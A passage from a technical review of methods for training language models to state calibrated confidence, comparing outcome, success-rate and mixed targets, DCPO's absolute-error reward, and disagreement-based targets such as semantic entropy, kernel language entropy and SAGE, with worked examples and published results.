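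There is some experimental evidence for soft targets from supervised training. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes to predict, before a model answers a question, whether it will get the answer wrong. They compared two kinds of label:

- whether the model's greedy answer is wrong (the answer it gives by always picking the likeliest next token)
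- the share of wrong answers among ten samples

The sampled error rate provably has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the model's error probability on a question. On three question-answering datasets and five models of up to 9 billion parameters, the soft label gave a higher AUROC in 13 of 15 comparisons and the same in the other two, with an average gain of 0.027. More samples also helped, raising the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA from 0.525 with three samples to 0.583 with ten.

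The gains did not extend to every task. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the soft label lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. The soft label also did not consistently improve probes that read the answer as well as the question.

Only part of this argument applies to reinforcement learning. A greedy label is biased as well as noisy, because a model can get its greedy answer wrong and still be right in most samples. Reinforcement learning uses outcomes from sampled answers, which are noisy but unbiased.

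### What a success rate leaves out

A model that states its confidence after answering can also take the answer into account, but training on success rates never rewards it for detecting that a particular answer is wrong. In the earlier example of 952 − 55, the success rate was 0.25, so the target was 0.25 for both the right answer, 897, and the wrong answer, 887. If the model answers 887, detects the subtraction error and lowers its confidence to 0.05, it receives a lower reward than if it had stated 0.25.

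So some of the variance in the outcomes is useful information. Suppose again that p is 0.6, but the model can sort its answers into two equally common kinds, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%. If the targets are single outcomes and the loss is squared error, the model does best to state 0.9 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. Its expected Brier score is then 0.15, compared with 0.24 if it always states 0.6. If the target is the success rate of eight samples, it does best to state 0.64 and 0.56. These values differ only because each answer is itself one of the eight samples.

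In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish response calibration, which concerns whether a given answer is right, from capability calibration, which concerns how likely the model is to solve the question. If the stated confidence depends only on the question and not on the model's answer, its expected squared errors against the two targets differ only by the variance of the outcome, so the same confidence minimises both.

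A reader with one answer wants to know whether it is right, but someone deciding whether to sample more answers needs the success rate. Yang and colleagues tested this second use by predicting the chance that at least one of k samples is right. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, predictions from a single outcome had a mean squared error of 0.054 for one sample and 0.154 for 64, compared with 0.047 and 0.013 for a probe trained on success rates. If the success rate is 0.2, a single answer is usually wrong, which suggests that the model can't solve the question, although at least one of 64 attempts would almost certainly be right.

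### Mixing the two targets

A compromise is to average the two:

target = λ × success rate + (1 − λ) × outcome

DCPO uses this target with λ = 0.5, and so do Wang and colleagues in CalibSFT, a supervised fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. In the subtraction example, the right answer gets a target of 0.625 and the wrong answer gets 0.125. The target for a right answer is always 1 − λ higher than the target for a wrong answer to the same question.

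Wang and colleagues show that the variance of the mixed target is

p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − λ)²(1 − 1/n)]

For p = 0.6 and eight samples, the three targets compare as follows.

| Target | Expected value | Variance | Gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (λ = 0) | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Mixture (λ = 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Success rate (λ = 1) | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0 |

They also prove that the mixture keeps the same optimum under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected score is best only at the true probability.

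1. The success rate and the outcome both have expected value p, so any weighted average of them does too.
2. A scoring rule gives a loss ℓ(c, 1) for a right answer and ℓ(c, 0) for a wrong one. They extend it to a soft target t by setting ℓ(c, t) = tℓ(c, 1) + (1 − t)ℓ(c, 0).
3. This is a straight line in t, so its expected value depends only on the expected value of t. For every c, the expected loss is therefore the same as with the outcome as the target, and it is lowest at c = p.

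For squared error, the extended loss is (c − t)² + t(1 − t), where t is the mixed target. The second term does not depend on c, so minimizing (c − t)² alone gives the same optimum.

The result holds for a confidence that depends only on the question. If the model can judge its own answers, the mixture pulls the best number for each answer towards p. Wang and colleagues work this out as well. If h is the chance that this answer is right, given what the model can see in it, the best number is

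αh + (1 − α)p, where α = 1 − λ + λ/n

In the example with two kinds of answer, if λ = 0.5 and there are eight samples, the best confidence to state is 0.77 for answers that are right 90% of the time and 0.43 for answers that are right 30% of the time. The model would be calibrated on average for the question but not for either kind of answer, so the mixture reduces noise but introduces bias.

Wang and colleagues argue against setting λ above 0.5 because a wrong answer to one question can then get a higher target than a right answer to another. With λ = 0.75, a right answer to a question with a success rate of 0.1 gets a target of 0.325, while a wrong answer to a question with a success rate of 0.9 gets 0.675. With λ at 0.5 or below, every right answer has a higher target than every wrong one, even across questions.

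### Experiments with different mixtures

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* compares five values of λ by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with groups of eight responses, and reports accuracy and ECE averaged over five benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tried the same five values in supervised fine-tuning of the same model. They calculated success rates from ten samples and averaged their results over eight mathematics benchmarks.

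| λ | DCPO accuracy | DCPO ECE | Fine-tuning AUROC | Fine-tuning Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 58.7% | 0.138 | 0.681 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 | 0.780 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.797 | 0.177 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 | 0.759 | 0.200 |
| 1 (success rate only) | 60.5% | 0.209 | 0.733 | 0.199 |

An equal mixture has the lowest ECE in the DCPO runs and the best figures in the fine-tuning runs. In the DCPO runs, though, its ECE is only 0.010 lower than with outcomes alone, and the published averages have no measure of variation between training runs. ECE rises by a larger amount once the success rate has most of the weight.

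Fine-tuning on outcomes alone gave poor results, but this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the numbers in its training data. If these are all 0 or 1, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right learns to write 1 about 70% of the time and 0 otherwise, instead of 0.7. With a proper reward, the average reward would be highest if the model stated 0.7, even though each target is 0 or 1.

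The DCPO results also differ between benchmarks. On MATH-500, where the model gets about 90% of the answers right, the success rate alone gave the lowest ECE, 0.038, compared with 0.049 for the mixture and 0.068 for outcomes alone. On AIME 2025, a much harder set of competition problems, the success rate alone did far worse:

| Target | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 28.3% | 0.141 | 0.723 |
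| Mixture | 28.3% | 0.130 | 0.951 |
| Success rate only | 30.0% | 0.433 | 0.836 |

The mixture has by far the highest AUROC on AIME 2025. But the benchmark has only 30 problems, with four answers to each, and only about 34 of those 120 answers are right.

Surprisingly, the success rate alone as a target gives a higher AUROC than outcomes alone, even though it gives the model no reason to tell right answers from wrong ones within a question. The same is true on AIME 2024 (0.852 against 0.831) and MATH-500 (0.874 against 0.864). This is probably because nearly all the pairs of answers that AUROC compares come from different questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it states 0.9 for every answer to the first half and 0.3 for every answer to the second, its AUROC is 0.81, although it can't tell a right answer from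 a wrong one to the same question. Measuring that ability would require computing AUROC separately within each question.

DCPO did not have the same advantage in discrimination when Wang and colleagues reran it. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO's original reward and with RLCR. Over three seeds, the average AUROC on mathematics was 0.784 for DCPO and 0.821 for RLCR. In single runs, DCPO had the lower ECE (0.122 against 0.145), and the Brier scores were almost equal (0.147 for DCPO and 0.144 for RLCR). These results compare whole methods rather than targets alone, because DCPO also updates the reasoning and the confidence separately.

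### The median problem in DCPO

DCPO's theorem on optimal confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but DCPO's reward is the negative absolute error, whose expected value is highest when the model states the median of the target. The median of the mixed target differs from its mean.

Take a question with p = 0.7, set λ = 0.5, and suppose for simplicity that the group's success rate is exactly 0.7. A right answer has a target of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85, and a wrong answer has a target of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The mean target is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70, but the median is 0.85, because 70% of the targets are 0.85. For a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the expected errors are:

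| Stated confidence | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.053 | 0.21 |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.30 |

Such a model maximizes DCPO's reward by stating 0.85 for answers that are right 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues' proof does not apply here because the absolute difference between c and t is not linear in t.

The distortion goes the other way on hard questions. With λ = 0.5, the best number to state is (1 + p)/2 if p is above 0.5 and p/2 if p is below. That gives 0.775 for p = 0.55 and 0.225 for p = 0.45. No number between 0.25 and 0.75 is ever the best one to state, yet the model needs that range for questions of middling difficulty. The effect is slightly weaker in real groups because their success rates vary. With eight samples and p = 0.7, the median target is 0.81 instead of 0.85.

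A model that could always tell whether its answer was right would state 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones under either reward. The choice between absolute and squared error therefore matters most for a model that judges its own answers badly.

How much this harms DCPO depends on the questions. The distortion disappears when p is 0 or 1, and p is close to 0 or 1 for many training questions. Wang and colleagues computed mixed targets for DeepScaleR, which DCPO also trains on, and 61% of those targets were exactly 0 or 1. When they reran DCPO, its ECE was only 0.064 on held-out DeepScaleR questions. Neither paper reports confidence separately for questions with intermediate success rates, where the distortion should be easiest to see.

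DCPO compares targets under absolute error, which favours stating only 0 or 1 when single outcomes are the only target. Its results therefore do not show how single outcomes would compare with the mixture under a proper reward.

### The same targets under squared error

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared the three targets under squared error, with a bonus for correctness and the same training procedure each time. It trained Cohere models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. In the first three rows of the table, the model states its confidence once, after answering. The last row is the paper's own method, in which the model also states a confidence before reasoning.

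| Target | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| Mixture (λ = 0.5) | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Success rate before reasoning, outcome after | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Among the three single-confidence versions, the mixture again has the lowest ECE, but at 30 billion parameters its ECE is almost the same as the outcome target's. Finlay and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint using the same 1,000 questions that these figures come from, which makes small differences harder to trust.

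They then tested both models on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Of the three targets, the mixture had the lowest ECE in three of the six model-dataset pairs, and the success rate had the lowest in the other three. The success rate had the highest AUROC in five of the six. As in the DCPO results, giving every answer to a question the same target does not seem to hurt AUROC over a whole benchmark. But the DCPO results also showed a large rise in ECE with success rates alone. That rise does not appear here, so it may be partly due to the absolute-error reward or to the very hard AIME problems.

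Finlay and colleagues argue that the right target depends on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of answering correctly, so they use the success rate as the target. After answering, it can also consider its reasoning and answer, so they use the outcome. Their method trains the model to state both confidences, and they evaluate the second.

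The second number has the same target as in the outcome-only version, but its ECE at 7 billion parameters is 0.028 instead of 0.092. They suggest that stating a number first makes the model estimate the question's difficulty before it commits to a line of reasoning, but they have not tested this directly. On the three unfamiliar datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the two statements when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. So the model's own answer gives it some information about whether it is right, but not much.

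To test the pairing of targets, they swapped them, using the outcome before reasoning and the success rate after answering. On the training type of problem, this made little difference at 7 billion parameters (an ECE of 0.024 when swapped and 0.028 in the original order) but a large one at 30 billion (0.087 and 0.022). On the unfamiliar datasets, swapping raised ECE in all six comparisons:

| Dataset | 7B original | 7B swapped | 30B original | 30B swapped |
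|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

The training schedules complicate this comparison. In the original order, the first stage rewards only the confidence stated before reasoning, for 400 of the 500 steps at 7 billion parameters and 100 at 30 billion. Finlay and colleagues describe a 400-step first stage for the swapped version without saying whether it applies to both sizes. If it does, the swapped 30-billion-parameter model trained with all the rewards together for only 100 steps, against 400 for the original. The 7-billion-parameter results are a fairer test, although the swapped version's first stage also rewarded correct answers, unlike the original's.

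## Targets from disagreement among the model's own samples

Without an answer key, a model can be trained to state uncertainty that matches how much its sampled answers to a question disagree. Shi and colleagues compare four measures of disagreement: one minus the share of the most common answer, semantic entropy, kernel language entropy, and their own measure, SAGE.

They use two groups of ten sampled answers to show what the simplest measure misses. In the first, six answers are A and four are B. In the second, six are A and the other four are B, C, D and E.

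### Counting the most common answer

Six of the ten answers in each group are A, so one minus the share of the most common answer is 0.4 for both. This measure does not depend on how the other answers are divided, so a model that alternates between two answers gets the same target as a model that has one frequent answer and otherwise guesses.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, use a similar measure, the share of 20 samples that agree with the model's greedy answer. This takes 20 comparisons, whereas grouping 20 free-text answers by meaning takes up to 190, one for each pair. The two measures differ when the greedy answer is not the most common one. In the earlier example of 952 − 55, 12 of the 20 samples were 887 and five were 897. If the greedy answer were 897, agreement with it would be 0.25 instead of 0.60.

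### Semantic entropy

Entropy takes every answer into account. If answer i makes up a share pᵢ of the samples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples agree and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n samples differ. Dividing by log n therefore gives a number between 0 and 1. The entropy is 0.67 for the first group and 1.23 for the second, and dividing by log 10 gives 0.29 and 0.53. Shi and colleagues print the formula without this divisor, but they require every target to lie between 0 and 1.

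Free-text answers first need sorting, because the same answer can take many forms. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and compute the entropy over clusters.

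In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers and 0.33 if the first two are merged. If token probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each cluster can replace them, as in Shi and colleagues' version.

The clustering is fairly reliable on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. But it has to treat any two answers as either the same or different. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) points out that requiring each answer to imply the other separates answers that differ only in added correct detail. For example, "Paris, on the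 Seine" implies "Paris", but not the reverse.

### Kernel language entropy

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces semantic entropy's clusters with degrees of similarity. Semantic entropy treats "apple" as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house", and the new measure is meant to capture that difference.

1. A kernel gives every pair of answers a similarity. Here, each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. The similarities form a table with n rows and n columns, and the kernel must be such that this table has no negative eigenvalues. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue measures how much weight the samples put on one independent direction of meaning.
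2. Dividing every entry by n makes the diagonal of the table add up to 1. The eigenvalues then also add up to 1. A table with these properties is a density matrix. The name comes from quantum physics, where such a matrix describes a mixture of states.
3. Since the eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1, we can treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy. This is the von Neumann entropy.

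With only two samples, whose similarity is r, the eigenvalues of the density matrix are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2.

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Entropy divided by log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

Two identical answers count as one meaning, two unrelated answers count as two, and anything between gets an intermediate value.

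Semantic entropy is a special case. If the similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the group with six As and four Bs has eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.4, with the rest zero. The von Neumann entropy then equals the semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a kernel with this property exists for any clustering.

They tested how well the measure detects wrong answers, without training any model to state it. Across 12 models and five datasets, with ten samples per question, it usually beat semantic entropy. For Llama 2 70B Chat, their best kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all five datasets. The smallest gain was on SQuAD (0.71 against 0.66), a reading-comprehension dataset used here without its passages, and the largest was on SVAMP (0.76 against 0.62), a set of arithmetic word problems.

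### Incompatible answers with similar wording

Kernel entropy depends entirely on the similarities. Shi and colleagues point out that general-purpose text embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, can place incompatible answers close together. Options A and B are both single letters, and 52 looks much like 53. They show the effect with a group of n answers that are all different but have the same high similarity r to one another. The density matrix has one large eigenvalue,

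(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

and n − 1 small ones, each equal to (1 − r)/n. As r approaches 1, the large eigenvalue approaches 1, the small ones approach 0, and the entropy vanishes. For ten answers that all contradict one another:

| Similarity between different answers | Largest eigenvalue | Entropy divided by log 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.12 |
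| 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.03 |

At a similarity of 0.99, a model that never gives the same answer twice would get a target of 0.03, which is close to certainty.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to a different version of the measure than the one Nikitin and colleagues tested. They used a model to classify whether one answer implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They then linked the answers in a graph, with a weight of zero for contradictions, and let similarity spread along the links as heat would. Two options correctly classified as contradictory have no direct link, however alike they look. They can still be scored as similar if both are linked to a third answer, or if the setting for how far similarity spreads is too high. Nikitin and colleagues left kernels based on embeddings to future work.

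### SAGE's kernel

SAGE combines similarity of wording with a check on whether the final answers match. For responses i and j, it first computes

wording similarity = exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where eᵢ is the embedding of response i without its uncertainty statement, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It then computes

answer similarity = c + (1 − c)mᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is 1 if the two final answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Equivalent answers therefore have an answer similarity of 1, and different answers have an answer similarity of c, the cross-answer floor. At c = 0 the measure uses hard separation, and at c = 1 it ignores the final answers altogether.

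The full kernel is

(wording similarity)^α × (answer similarity)^β

with 1 on the diagonal. Shi and colleagues set α and β to 1 and c to 0.8 in their main experiments. They turn the kernel into a density matrix, compute its von Neumann entropy and divide by log n, where n is 20.

The test for equivalent answers depends on the task:

- Multiple-choice answers match if they have the same option label.
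- Numbers match if they are equal once written in a standard form.
- Symbolic expressions match if a checker finds them mathematically equivalent, so x + 1 and 1 + x match but x + 1 and x + 2 do not.
- Free-text answers match if they are known aliases of each other or if each implies the other.

We can now apply all four measures to the two groups. Suppose responses with the same answer have identical embeddings, and responses with different answers have a wording similarity of 0.95.

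| Measure | Six A, four B | Six A, one each of B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the most common answer's share | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Semantic entropy divided by log 10 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Kernel entropy from embeddings | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| SAGE with c = 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| SAGE with c = 0 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

Kernel entropy from embeddings barely reflects the disagreement. SAGE recovers some of it at c = 0.8 and all of it at c = 0. In this example, SAGE at c = 0 equals semantic entropy because samples that give the same answer use the same wording.

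### A higher floor never raises the target

In the table, SAGE's target is lower at c = 0.8 than at c = 0. A higher floor never raises the target, though for some groups the two targets are equal. In *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012) proved that multiplying one such kernel by another, entry by entry, never lowers the entropy if both kernels have non-negative entries and the multiplying kernel has equal entries on its diagonal. SAGE multiplies the wording kernel by the answer kernel, so its entropy is at least that of the wording kernel alone, which is what SAGE uses at c = 1. The same argument covers any two values of the floor. For example, lowering c from 0.8 to 0.4 multiplies the kernel by another answer kernel with a floor of 0.5, so it cannot lower the entropy.

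Take 20 responses in which every pair has a wording similarity of 0.8. SAGE's targets are then:

| Final answers | c = 0 | c = 0.8 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 agree | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Evenly split over four options | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

A higher floor also narrows the gap between full agreement and an even four-way split, from 0.33 at c = 0 to 0.13 at c = 0.8 and to zero at c = 1. Full agreement still gets 0.35 because the measure includes variation in wording and reasoning as well as in answers.

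Shi and colleagues' published figures go in the opposite direction. On MATH-500, their average target rises from 0.19 at c = 0 to 0.47 at c = 1. They use the same sampled responses for every value of c, so their formula cannot produce this result. One minus the entropy would rise with c, so a sign may have been reversed somewhere between the formula and the figures. The standard deviation of their targets does fall as c rises, from 0.24 to 0.15, consistent with the narrower range in the example.

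The discrepancy affects their argument for a soft floor. They say that hard separation compresses the scale of the target, but under their formula, hard separation gives every group its highest possible target.

### The scale set by normalization

Dividing by log n means the target is 1 only when no two of the n responses have anything in common. If a question has only a few possible answers, differences between the answers alone can't bring the target near 1. When 20 samples split evenly over four options and nothing else varies, the entropy is log 4, so the target is log 4 / log 20, or about 0.46. Yet the model is guessing, and if one of the four options is right, 75% of its answers are wrong.

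SAGE's floor of 0.8 lowers the ceiling further. The table shows the targets for 20 samples that split evenly and differ only in their answers.

| Number of different answers | One minus the most common answer's share | Entropy divided by log 20 | SAGE with c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

SAGE can give higher values than these only if the wording varies. In the earlier example, 20 responses that all agreed but had a wording similarity of 0.8 got a target of 0.35. Here, an even split over four options with identical wording gets 0.20. A model trained on this target could therefore be rewarded for stating more uncertainty when it phrases one answer in many ways than when it guesses among four answers.

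The result also depends on the number of samples. For an even split over four options, the normalized entropy is 0.60 with 10 samples, 0.46 with 20 and 0.30 with 100, although the model's behaviour is the same. Dividing by log 4 would give 1 for any number of samples, but it requires knowing how many answers are possible. Either way, the number measures how spread out the answers are, and converting it to a probability of error takes a further step.

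In Shi and colleagues' plots of targets for the same sampled responses, the most-common-answer measure covers a broad range, while semantic entropy and kernel entropy stay near the low end. Shi and colleagues attribute this to hard clusters and misleading embeddings, but normalization may also explain part of it. If they divided semantic entropy by log 20, responses split equally between two answers would get a target of 0.23 even with perfect clustering, compared with 0.50 under the most-common-answer measure.

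### Estimating entropy from a few samples

Entropy computed from a small group is also too low on average, because rare answers often don't appear in it. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) note that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general and that methods of this kind typically use only about ten samples.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared semantic entropy computed by counting ten samples with a more accurate estimate based on 100 samples and their token probabilities, using five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04. The ten-sample estimate, which cannot exceed log 10 (2.30), was therefore typically off by 1.3 to 1.4. On HotpotQA, the typical error was between 0.3 and 0.8.

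A classic estimate of the chance that the next sample will be a new answer is the number of answers that appear only once divided by the number of samples. This is zero for the group with six As and four Bs, but 0.4 for the group with six As and one each of B, C, D and E. A standard correction to the entropy lowers the observed shares to make room for unseen answers and gives extra weight to the rare answers that did appear. It leaves the first group's entropy almost unchanged, at 0.68, but raises the second group's from 1.23 to 1.84.

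The bias is therefore largest for the questions on which the model's answers vary most, and these need the highest targets. McCabe and colleagues developed a correction that also uses the similarity between answers, and it cut the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead varies the number of samples, stopping once it has estimated the entropy to a chosen precision.

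### Does a discontinuous target matter?

Shi and colleagues argue that semantic entropy gives a discontinuous reward. If the wording of one response changed gradually, the entropy would stay the same until the response crossed into another cluster, and then jump. In the group with six As and four Bs, for example, moving one B into its own cluster raises the normalized entropy from 0.29 to 0.39. They argue that such a target gives weak guidance on how to change the stated uncertainty.

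The jumps exist, but training does not depend on the slope of the target. A policy gradient multiplies the slope of the log probability of the text the model wrote by the advantage, which is treated as a constant. The calculation therefore does not include how the target would have changed if one of the sampled answers had been slightly different. In Shi and colleagues' set-up, the targets are also fixed during training, because they come from samples that the base model generated beforehand.

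The reward needs to change gradually with the stated uncertainty, and a squared-error reward does so for any target, whichever formula produced it. If the target is 0.29, stating 0.4 earns −0.012, stating 0.5 earns −0.044 and stating 0.6 earns −0.096.

Coarseness could still do harm in two other ways. One is low resolution, where questions that deserve different targets get the same one, as with the two groups that both score 0.4. With 20 samples, the most-common-answer measure can take 20 values, in steps of 0.05, which is already finer than the scale from 0 to 10 that Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model used to state its confidence. Semantic entropy can take several hundred values with 20 samples, because it depends on the size of every cluster and not only the largest.

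The targets are also noisy: two questions on which the model behaves the same way can get different targets because of chance differences in the samples or errors in clustering them. If two responses state uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.4, a target of 0.29 favours the first and a target of 0.39 favours the second, so one misplaced sample can reverse what the model learns from that question.

A smooth kernel can reduce the noise from clustering errors. If 20 samples agree but the clustering wrongly splits one off, semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.07. A kernel that gave the odd response a similarity of 0.9 to the others would raise it only to 0.02. But a smooth kernel can't remove sampling noise. If the most common answer has a probability of 0.6, its share of 20 samples has a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice the step size of the coarsest measure. Under squared error, this noise slows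 learning but mostly averages out over many questions, unlike the downward bias in entropy.

### Semantic entropy as a guide to gradient variance

A related paper from the same research group criticises semantic entropy in a different role. Some methods use disagreement among samples to decide how strongly each question should influence a GRPO update, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, ask whether semantic entropy is a good guide for this. They identify two problems:

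- Semantic entropy depends only on the share of samples in each cluster. It ignores how far apart the clusters are and how much the responses within a cluster vary. A response with one small slip can count as just as different from the right answer as one that is wrong from the start. They call this the anisotropic gap.
- It also ignores the rewards. Ten different wrong answers have high entropy, but they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. If five of the answers were right, the entropy would be lower but the group would be much more useful for training. They call this the calibration gap, although it has nothing to do with the calibration of stated confidence.

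They address the first problem with two measures based on embeddings. Cosine dispersion is the average distance between pairs of answers. If every two different answers were a distance of 1 apart, cosine dispersion would equal the chance that two randomly drawn samples differ. That chance is 0.48 for the group with six As and four Bs and 0.60 for the group with five different answers. Barycentric transport measures how far the clusters lie from their common centre. For the second problem, they add a factor that gives more weight to questions whose rewards vary more.

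They then measured how well each quantity tracks the success rate and the variance of the gradient across a question's samples. The table gives the rank correlations for two sets of math problems. A good measure of uncertainty should have a strong negative correlation with the success rate.

| Measure | MATH, success rate | MATH, gradient variance | Olympiad, success rate | Olympiad, gradient variance |
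|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −0.317 | 0.285 | −0.424 | −0.066 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.733 | 0.406 | −0.435 | 0.165 |
| Cosine dispersion | −0.660 | 0.578 | −0.467 | 0.136 |
| Barycentric transport | −0.728 | 0.610 | −0.452 | 0.147 |

On MATH, the new measures track gradient variance better than semantic entropy does, which supports the criticism. On the Olympiad problems, all the measures correlate weakly with gradient variance, and semantic entropy has the highest correlation.

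For training stated confidence, though, the success rate matters more than gradient variance. Semantic entropy has the strongest correlation with the success rate of the four measures on MATH, and close to the strongest on the Olympiad problems. The failure that Zhang and colleagues describe is therefore not a reason to reject semantic entropy as a target for stated uncertainty. However, a rank correlation only tests the ordering of questions, so a measure can do well on it and still give targets that are far too low.

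"Fails" is also a strong word for the training results. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached an accuracy of 66.2% with plain GRPO, 71.8% with updates weighted by semantic entropy and 73.8% with barycentric transport and the reward factor. Semantic entropy weighting thus achieved 5.6 of the 7.6 percentage points gained over plain GRPO.

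## Turning the reward into an update of the confidence statement

A response contains reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence, and training methods differ in which of these the reward updates. In joint training, as in RLCR, one reward covers the whole response, and GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. Other methods give the confidence tokens a separate reward or train only those tokens.

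### One reward for the whole response

Suppose a model answers a question four times, gets two answers right, and states the confidences below. The table gives RLCR's rewards and advantages, along with the two separate advantages DCPO would compute. DCPO's target here is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Stated confidence | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage, all tokens | DCPO advantage, reasoning and answer | DCPO advantage, confidence |
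|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | +1.23 | +1 | +0.94 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.51 | +0.51 | +1 | −0.47 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.47 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.27 | −1 | +0.94 |

Under RLCR, a right answer with a confidence of 0.3 has a positive advantage, so the update makes 0.3 more likely after that answer. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 has a negative advantage, even though 0.1 is a better confidence for a wrong answer than 0.9. These errors mostly cancel over many responses, because the updates change the probability of each confidence only relative to others that could follow the same answer. After a wrong answer, 0.9 has a much lower advantage than 0.1, so the model still learns to state 0.1 rather than 0.9. But the correctness part of the reward makes the confidence updates noisier.

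The calibration part of the reward also affects the reasoning. At the same stated confidence c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one, with 1 coming from correctness and 2c − 1 from the Brier term. The Brier term adds 0.8 to the incentive to answer correctly at c = 0.9 but subtracts 0.8 at c = 0.1, where a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one.

### DCPO's argument for a gradient conflict

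*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. For a given question, let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the response's confidence. The model's accuracy p is the average of R, and its average confidence m is the average of φ. The calibration loss ℓ(m, p) grows as m moves away from p. The argument makes two assumptions:

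- The model is overconfident, so m is above p.
- Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive.

The proof then computes the inner product of the accuracy gradient and the calibration gradient, which is negative when they conflict. It uses the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the parameters by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. The result is

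−(∂ℓ/∂m) × Cov(R, φ)

Both factors after the minus sign are positive under the assumptions, so the inner product is negative. Intuitively, correct responses have higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, but calibration requires average confidence to fall.

However, the proof treats the target as fixed when it computes the calibration gradient. By the paper's own definition the target is the model's accuracy, which rises as well. With squared error as the loss, including this effect changes the inner product to

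2(m − p) × (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

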